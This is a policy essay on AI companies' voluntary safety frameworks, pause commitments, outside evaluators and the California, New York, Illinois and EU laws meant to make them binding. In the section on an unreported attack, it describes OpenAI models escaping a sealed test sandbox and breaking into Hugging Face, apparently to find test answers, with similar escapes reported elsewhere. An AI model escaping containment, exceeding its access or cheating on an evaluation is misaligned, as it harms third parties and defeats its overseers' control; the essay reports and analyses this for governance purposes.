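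| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Outside checks | Review of some Risk Reports; yearly check of procedure | Tests and opinions from outsiders where OpenAI thinks them useful | Outside experts "as needed" |
| If rivals have weaker safeguards | No duty to delay; existing protections against misuse stay | May lower its requirements, under conditions | May count this in favour of release |

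Even an outside assessor depends on what the company lets it publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster, which is a serious reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the missing evidence mattered. But readers can't check METR's judgement against that evidence, so they have to trust it.

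### Clauses about rivals

All three companies' frameworks take competitors into account. Google's staff may consider whether another public model has the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards, since releasing one more such model would then add little risk. The news report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) links OpenAI's provision to the pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI promised that before lowering its requirements in response to a rival, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

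Anthropic's clauses instead list when it will delay. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

If three companies reach this threshold together, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both of its commitments to delay. The first does not apply because Anthropic is not in the lead, and the second does not apply because the careless company cannot make a strong safety argument. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

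It makes some sense for a company to consider what others have done. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, blocking the same explanation elsewhere protects few people. But the added risks can compound when several companies reason this way in turn. If five companies each add 10% to the existing risk, which each considers acceptable, the total rises by about 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61).

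### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The first shared promises came in July 2023, when seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly what the models could do.

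They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound. The promise covered companies that make generators and did not commit social platforms to displaying the marks. The missing labels that Indicator found on five platforms in 2025 and 2026 were therefore not clear violations, but they meant the public got little benefit from the marks.

In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta later joined. It publishes technical reports on testing and on what a framework should contain, and Google cites them in its framework. The Forum is the field's closest equivalent to the IETF, but its members are the companies whose conduct is in question, and it does not certify compliance.

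The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were closer to a specification. Sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) called the commitments an important step towards common standards.

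However, each company could choose its own thresholds, and they chose differently. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it labels exploratory, but OpenAI has no equivalent.

The Seoul text also has no exception for what rivals do. A promise not to deploy a model above the threshold is hard to reconcile with a framework under which another company's weaker safeguards count in favour of deployment. No government or standards body has the power to rule on the conflict, because the Seoul commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty.

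### What happened when outsiders kept score

By mid-2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That was well short of the twenty that had signed at Seoul, but two years earlier no company had published one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises, giving credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that promise, so the other five averaged about 54%.

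A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it acted without disclosing it. Companies have a fair reason to withhold security details, which might help a thief. They could still describe their goals or commission an outside check and publish the result, but most gave the public no way to tell whether they had acted.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later scored the twelve frameworks themselves against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. Their scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had quantified the risk it would tolerate or stated which capabilities would make it pause development.

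A company that accepts the Seoul commitments has not agreed to meet the standards of the nuclear or aviation industries, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that it broke 65% of its promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* used a panel of experts and gave no company more than a C+ in either of its 2025 editions, but the institute campaigns for limits on AI and is not neutral. All these scores predate the changes of 2026.

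Still, the results resemble what happened with DMARC. At Seoul the companies agreed to publish a safety framework by a deadline, and anyone could check whether they had. Twelve published one, but the frameworks were weakest on the parts that would have been most burdensome to honour.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the original policy the company would have paused if it could not put the next level of safeguards in place in time.

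The version that Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February separates plans that the company expects to carry out whatever others do from recommendations for the whole industry. In the policy, Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Suppose three companies each create a 1% chance of catastrophe per year. If the most careful one stops, the total falls from about 3% to about 2%. But if the other two then become less careful and their risk rises to 1.5% each, the total returns to about 3%, and the careful company has lost its business without reducing the overall risk.

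If the pause instead persuades one of the other companies to improve its safeguards and halve its risk, the total risk falls to 1.5%. Nobody knows which response is more likely. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before events had tested it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that competitors follow a good example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become "much more interested" in the practice. If this effect is as strong as Amodei believes, it weakens the case for dropping the promise to pause, since competitors might also copy a pause. Both views can be right only if companies copy practices that require little sacrifice but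 not those that require a lot. That is plausible, but it means the Race to the Top is least useful for the most important decisions.

GovAI worries that rivals will now weaken their own frameworks. It also sees value in a company being honest about what it can't promise, which is the best defence of the change. A government that relied on a promise to pause, and learned in a crisis that the company had never expected to keep it, would be worse off than one told so beforehand.

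The February rewrite was the largest of several changes. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger before reaching the level below. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its next security standard had to stop, and eight days later it announced that the standard was in effect. Other changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, for instance, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

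Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and several are good. For example, it argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards rather than from the few employees able to steal a model. But unlike a domain owner who finds DMARC inconvenient, Anthropic can edit its own specification the week before a deadline. It has published nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

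Anthropic has kept some of the promises that replaced the old one. The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. The company must also publish safety goals and report on its progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around its own bioweapon filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic designed the test and graded the result itself, and it had said beforehand that it was moderately confident of reaching the goal.

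### The November statement and the November delay

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

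*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters also gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of its market debut. A former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Investors seem to have been less troubled, since the share price rose 17% that day, according to the Associated Press, though nobody can tell what the price would have been without the statement.

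Less than two weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model follows its users' intentions and human values). The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

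Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no incident had caused it. It came nine months after Anthropic had stopped promising to pause, which shows that a company can hold back without a binding commitment. But the old policy might have required a much longer delay, because it set no time limit on a pause. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days.

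Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The simplest version of the collective action argument predicts a fall, because the company had accepted a cost that its rivals had not. Investors may have thought that a safer product would sell better or that the delay would prevent an expensive accident. They may also have been reacting to rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that its models had made a breakthrough in code-breaking. One morning's trading is not conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that caution always loses a company money.

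### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff are often the first who can notice that a company is not following its framework. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of what they may tell outsiders. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

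The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that shares secrets with an outside evaluator needs rules about how staff do it, and someone may have broken them. The same rules can protect a company from embarrassment. Either way, the episode is likely to make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator, which would make it harder for evaluators to find problems.

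In its policy, Anthropic promises not to retaliate against employees who report that the company is breaking the policy, and not to use contracts that stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These promises leave open the harder case of an employee who has to reveal confidential details to explain what is wrong.

### A limit that several companies could share

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed a common rule limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman signed the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It says that the limits should evolve and that companies should have to show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each one (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Altman and Brockman also say they would rather never build superintelligence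 than give up human control over the future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Downes dismisses the proposal as a way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is partly fair, because the limits would loosen as companies grew more confident in their safeguards, and the proposal does not set the first limit. But it does include a single scale for all companies, which the Seoul commitments lacked. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested such a scale a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

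The scale is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the words that really came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

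As a measure, perplexity has an advantage over the amount of computing power a company uses because it also reflects better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. Mowshowitz also quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. OpenAI published them anyway, before anyone else had agreed to do the same.

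Anthropic replied within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan also described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit: loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve problems.

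A simple case shows all three drawbacks. Suppose the agreed limit is a perplexity of 4, and two companies stop pretraining when they reach it. One then spends ten times as much as the other on reinforcement learning, and its finished model is far better at hacking. Both companies have complied, because the limit doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Their compliance would be purely nominal, and the rule would have encouraged it.

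Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the measurement. Perplexity depends on the text being predicted, and OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict the company's own private code, so other companies can't run the same test on their models. A shared limit would need a common text that no company had used in training, and an independent party to keep it secret. These requirements can be met, and meeting them would give the field something close to its first conformance test.

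### How far the comparison with technical standards goes

Pausing fits the adoption condition well. When a company delays a model, it alone loses sales and some of its lead, while the benefit goes to everyone an accident might have harmed, including its competitors' customers. A bank that signs its email is in a similar position.

There is also no relying party that refuses AI models whose makers break their safety promises. A hospital chooses a model on price and performance, and gains little by rejecting one because its maker skipped a bioweapons test. Chrome could penalise unencrypted sites partly because those sites endangered its own users. A government could take on Chrome's role by passing laws and requiring audits, but none of the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 created such a role.

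The comparison with technical standards is weaker on evidence, because outsiders can't check compliance with a safety framework as easily. Anyone can look up a domain's DMARC record, a researcher can scan a million domains every night, and Indicator could send a test picture through Instagram. A safety framework has no data format to check. Outsiders can read the document, test the released model and ask questions, but the decisive facts are often about models that only the company's staff have used. More transparency would help, but even with full access, deciding whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" takes judgement and can't be automated like a DMARC scan.

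HTTPS needed millions of site owners to act, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. With so few companies, the joint switch that Farrell and Saloner described is more realistic, and the quick exchange of loss curves between OpenAI and Anthropic is a small step towards one. But a high adoption rate is much less reassuring for safety frameworks than it was for HTTPS. A website that stays on HTTP exposes only its own visitors, whereas if one AI company in five ignores the rules, the danger may be almost as great as before, even though adoption is 80%.

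Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that companies can also gain from being careful, though the evidence comes mainly from him and he has an interest in the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much those practices help with hiring. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic draws others into the race for more powerful AI by taking part in it.

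Even so, private gain would explain which practices companies have adopted. Publishing a framework or a Risk Report costs little and may attract staff and customers, and these practices have spread. An open-ended pause is far more costly for a company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise of one while continuing to publish. If this explanation is right, companies will keep adding reports, evaluators and short delays voluntarily, but will accept long delays only when their rivals must too.

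## Whether law and outside audits make safety frameworks binding

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can fine those that don't. The companies still decide how strict their frameworks are, so a company can comply by promising little and keeping that promise.

### The duty to publish and comply

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, puts its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists ten matters that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of models that a company uses only internally.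 The company has to describe its own approach to each. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false statements about its compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The smallest company with the full set of duties earns that much in less than a day.

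Earlier drafts of SB 53 had a higher top penalty, $10 million. One clause would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators dropped both provisions to meet opponents' concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the final law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

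*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the design more favourably, as one in which companies choose their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. So far, the checking is less developed than the rest. Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but they write the summaries themselves and the public cannot see them.

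### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The company had no definitive test for that ability and relied on proxy tests and its staff's judgement. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous.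 The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

A court hearing such a case would first have to interpret a document the defendant wrote. Vague wording would help the defendant, so legal liability gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A company that promises an outside test of every model and skips one would have broken the law, while a company that promises outside tests "where appropriate" and never runs any probably would not have.

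### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in a sealed test environment, but they found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the outside and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own experiment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

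SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Most of the definition covers only events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, where catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

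According to Mission Local, a state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Institute for Law & AI says it is "far from clear" whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois required one. The point is arguable because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself. The question might not have arisen under an earlier draft, before legislators narrowed several kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

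The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody outside the other companies knows whether they have had any.

State officials then turned to their general powers. California's Attorney General opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Alabama began its own inquiry under ordinary consumer protection law (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). A subpoena can obtain internal records that no watchdog could, which may matter more to a large company than a $1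 million fine, but it comes after the harm. There is no public sign yet of a fine under SB 53.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Three other sets of rules cover the same companies.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
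| Content of the framework | Company's choice on listed matters | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Names the risks and the steps; company sets the acceptable level |
| Who checks | Attorney General, mostly after the event | An office in the state's financial regulator | A yearly independent auditor | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
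| Enforcement so far | One public allegation; no known fine | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Little time for any |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. They cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

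Unlike California, New York could tighten its requirements without passing another law, because a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Companies must also report incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days.

The EU comes closest to prescribing what a framework must contain. Its AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable levels of risk, give their framework to the AI Office, and normally use qualified outside evaluators. They still decide how much risk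 is acceptable, but must justify the decision. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for manipulation, which American law allows, but the code requires signatories to set one.

Signing the EU's code of practice is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act another way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules, concludes that the EU's regime covers more models and a wider range of harms than any US state law.

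### Whether companies stop at the level the law checks

The first of the five predictions is that adoption will stop at the level the gatekeeper checks. A duty to publish should therefore produce published frameworks of uneven strength, and the companies' documents fit that prediction. SB 53 requires each company to describe how it uses outside assessors and governs itself internally. Anthropic requires an outside review of some reports. OpenAI and Google leave the use of outsiders to their own judgement, and Google does not name who decides. All of these approaches appear to be lawful.

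This is a weak test, because the three companies had frameworks before SB 53 existed and the law did not create the differences. A better test is what happened to an existing promise. In February 2026, with SB 53 in force, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The law required it to publish the new text and a justification, and it did. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute judges that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

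Some conduct goes beyond what the law requires, such as the outside reviews that Anthropic's trust can demand. In August OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's framework already called for safeguards while developing such a model. The threat of a penalty may have helped persuade OpenAI to follow the framework, or it may have done so anyway. The prediction therefore holds for the minimum that all companies meet, but it does not explain everything a particular company does.

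What the laws require may reflect what companies were already willing to do. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

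### Audits, and who may carry them out

From January 2028, Illinois will require companies with revenue above $500 million to pay for a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins say California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The company must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

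The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to an established body of rules. AI auditing has no comparable rules, so the first auditors will have to decide much of what the duty requires.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess AI risks (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must join a public register from January 2029, and the state can remove those who break the rules (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)).

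A list of recognised auditors resembles a browser's root store. But a browser also blocks sites without a valid certificate, whereas SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of releasing a model. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier version would have gone further by creating a state commission to write the audit standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

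SB 813 gives companies one incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider an audit done to the recognised standard, though it does not settle the case. A company that expects lawsuits could find such an audit worth paying for.

Auditors will find it hard to stay independent in such a small field. SB 813 lets an auditor take a fee from the company it examines, provided the fee does not depend on the result. But an auditor with five clients would still lose a fifth of its income if one left after a bad report, while a certificate authority with thousands of customers loses little by refusing one. Early drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

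Experts move between these roles. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the companies' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show that few people have this expertise and that many employers want them, but they are not evidence that *Trust but Verify* is biased.

### A law that waited for its standards

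The EU has already had to postpone rules in its AI Act because the technical specifications were late. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It sets general requirements for these systems, including accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to "harmonised standards" from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

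CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

The delay had a reasonable justification. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what "accuracy" required, and authorities in 27 countries might have disagreed. But the delay also meant that slow technical work postponed a legal duty. Companies send engineers to standards committees, and companies that dislike a rule benefit when the work runs late, even if nobody delays it on purpose.

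For general-purpose models, by contrast, the EU put the duties into the AI Act and had a code drafted in less than a year, without waiting for harmonised standards. The code is less precise than a technical standard would be, but companies have had to meet the underlying duties since August 2025. Illinois has taken a similar risk by setting a date for audits before anyone has agreed how to conduct them.

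### Other possible gatekeepers

Chrome could change how websites behaved because it checked every connection, could refuse one, and protected its own users by doing so. Each candidate for that role with AI models fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

The US government can quickly cut off access to an AI model. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, it issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. But the directive did not penalise a company for breaking a safety framework. The government also has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test models before release, but these are voluntary, as is the wider testing scheme that the White House set up in June.

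A government could go further as a buyer, without a new law for the whole industry. The order that made US agencies adopt DMARC applied only to the government's own domains, and a similar order could require agencies to buy only audited models. Suppliers that wanted government contracts would have a reason to pay for audits, though companies could still sell unaudited models to everyone else.

Cloud providers could switch off the computers a model runs on. SB 1047 would have given companies that supply computing power some duties, but it never became law. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build models and have invested in the companies they host, so cutting off a careless developer could mean losing a major customer and damaging an investment.

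Large customers can put security conditions in their contracts and have good reason to if a failure would expose their own data, but they have much less reason to protect third parties. Hugging Face was attacked during an internal test, and another company's contract for a finished product might not have covered that.

Insurers pay for harm to third parties only up to the limit of the policy. If a policy covers $500 million and an accident causes $10 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $9.5 billion. It might demand good protection against ordinary break-ins but give less attention to the catastrophes that safety frameworks mainly address. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for those catastrophes.

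Investors gained a stronger legal position when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, because shareholders can sue a listed company over materially false or misleading statements in its filings. If exposing such a statement cuts a $1 trillion company's value by 1%, shareholders lose $10 billion, which is 10,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. They would recover only part of that, and only if they could prove their case, but the threat is still far larger than that of the penalty.

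However, securities law protects a company that discloses a risk, whether or not the company reduces that risk. Anthropic's November statement to investors about automated research, for instance, was more alarming than its safety document from the day before. A company that warns shareholders it may weaken its safety policy is better protected from their lawsuits if it does, but the warning does nothing for people who own no shares.

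### The dispute over a federal law

A federal law could replace much of this state legislation. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed a separate attempt to override state laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. In late September 2026, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation (WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026)).

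Anthropic had supported SB 53, and in 2026 it circulated its own confidential bill in Congress. Politico published the text on 16 October. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed and would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

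The requirement to prove imminent risk would be hard to meet because the company holds most of the evidence about an unreleased model. By the time a government could show that a catastrophe was imminent, it might have little time left to prevent it. Web certificates put the burden on the site instead. A site must show a valid certificate or the browser's connection fails, even if nobody has proved that a site with an expired certificate is about to harm anyone.

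State rules for these models do not yet conflict much, though companies have a fair complaint about conflicting rules. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and CSIS finds the same four duties across the state laws: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The main difference is that Illinois requires an outside audit. A federal law that overrode the state laws without requiring its own audit would save companies little paperwork and remove the only compulsory outside check before any audits had begun.

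### The case against binding rules now

Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while late rules may leave people unprotected. The history of safety frameworks supports the worry about early rules. If a legislature had enacted Anthropic's February threshold for automated research, companies would now have to measure themselves against a definition that Anthropic has since abandoned. OpenAI's duty to protect GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the model's autonomy, which the company could not definitively test, and a judge would have no better test.

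Audits can go wrong in the same way. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors' work, and warned that a register would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust (Citizen Portal). A poor audit could be worse than none if customers and officials relied on it, just as a law requiring WEP, the flawed Wi-Fi encryption, would only have spread it further.

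These arguments are strong against writing capability thresholds into law but much weaker against checking whether a company did what it promised. An auditor with access to records can check whether a company ran a test before release, or whether the responsible executive saw the result, without a mature science of evaluation. Reporting an escape requires even less, since California could mandate a report whenever a model leaves its test environment and enters someone else's computers, without deciding how dangerous the model is.

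Waiting also limits the evidence available. The Institute for Law & AI argues that mandatory incident reports narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, and that observing real events can help settle disagreements about the risks. If companies can keep most failures to themselves, the methods will mature more slowly, which prolongs the argument that they are immature.
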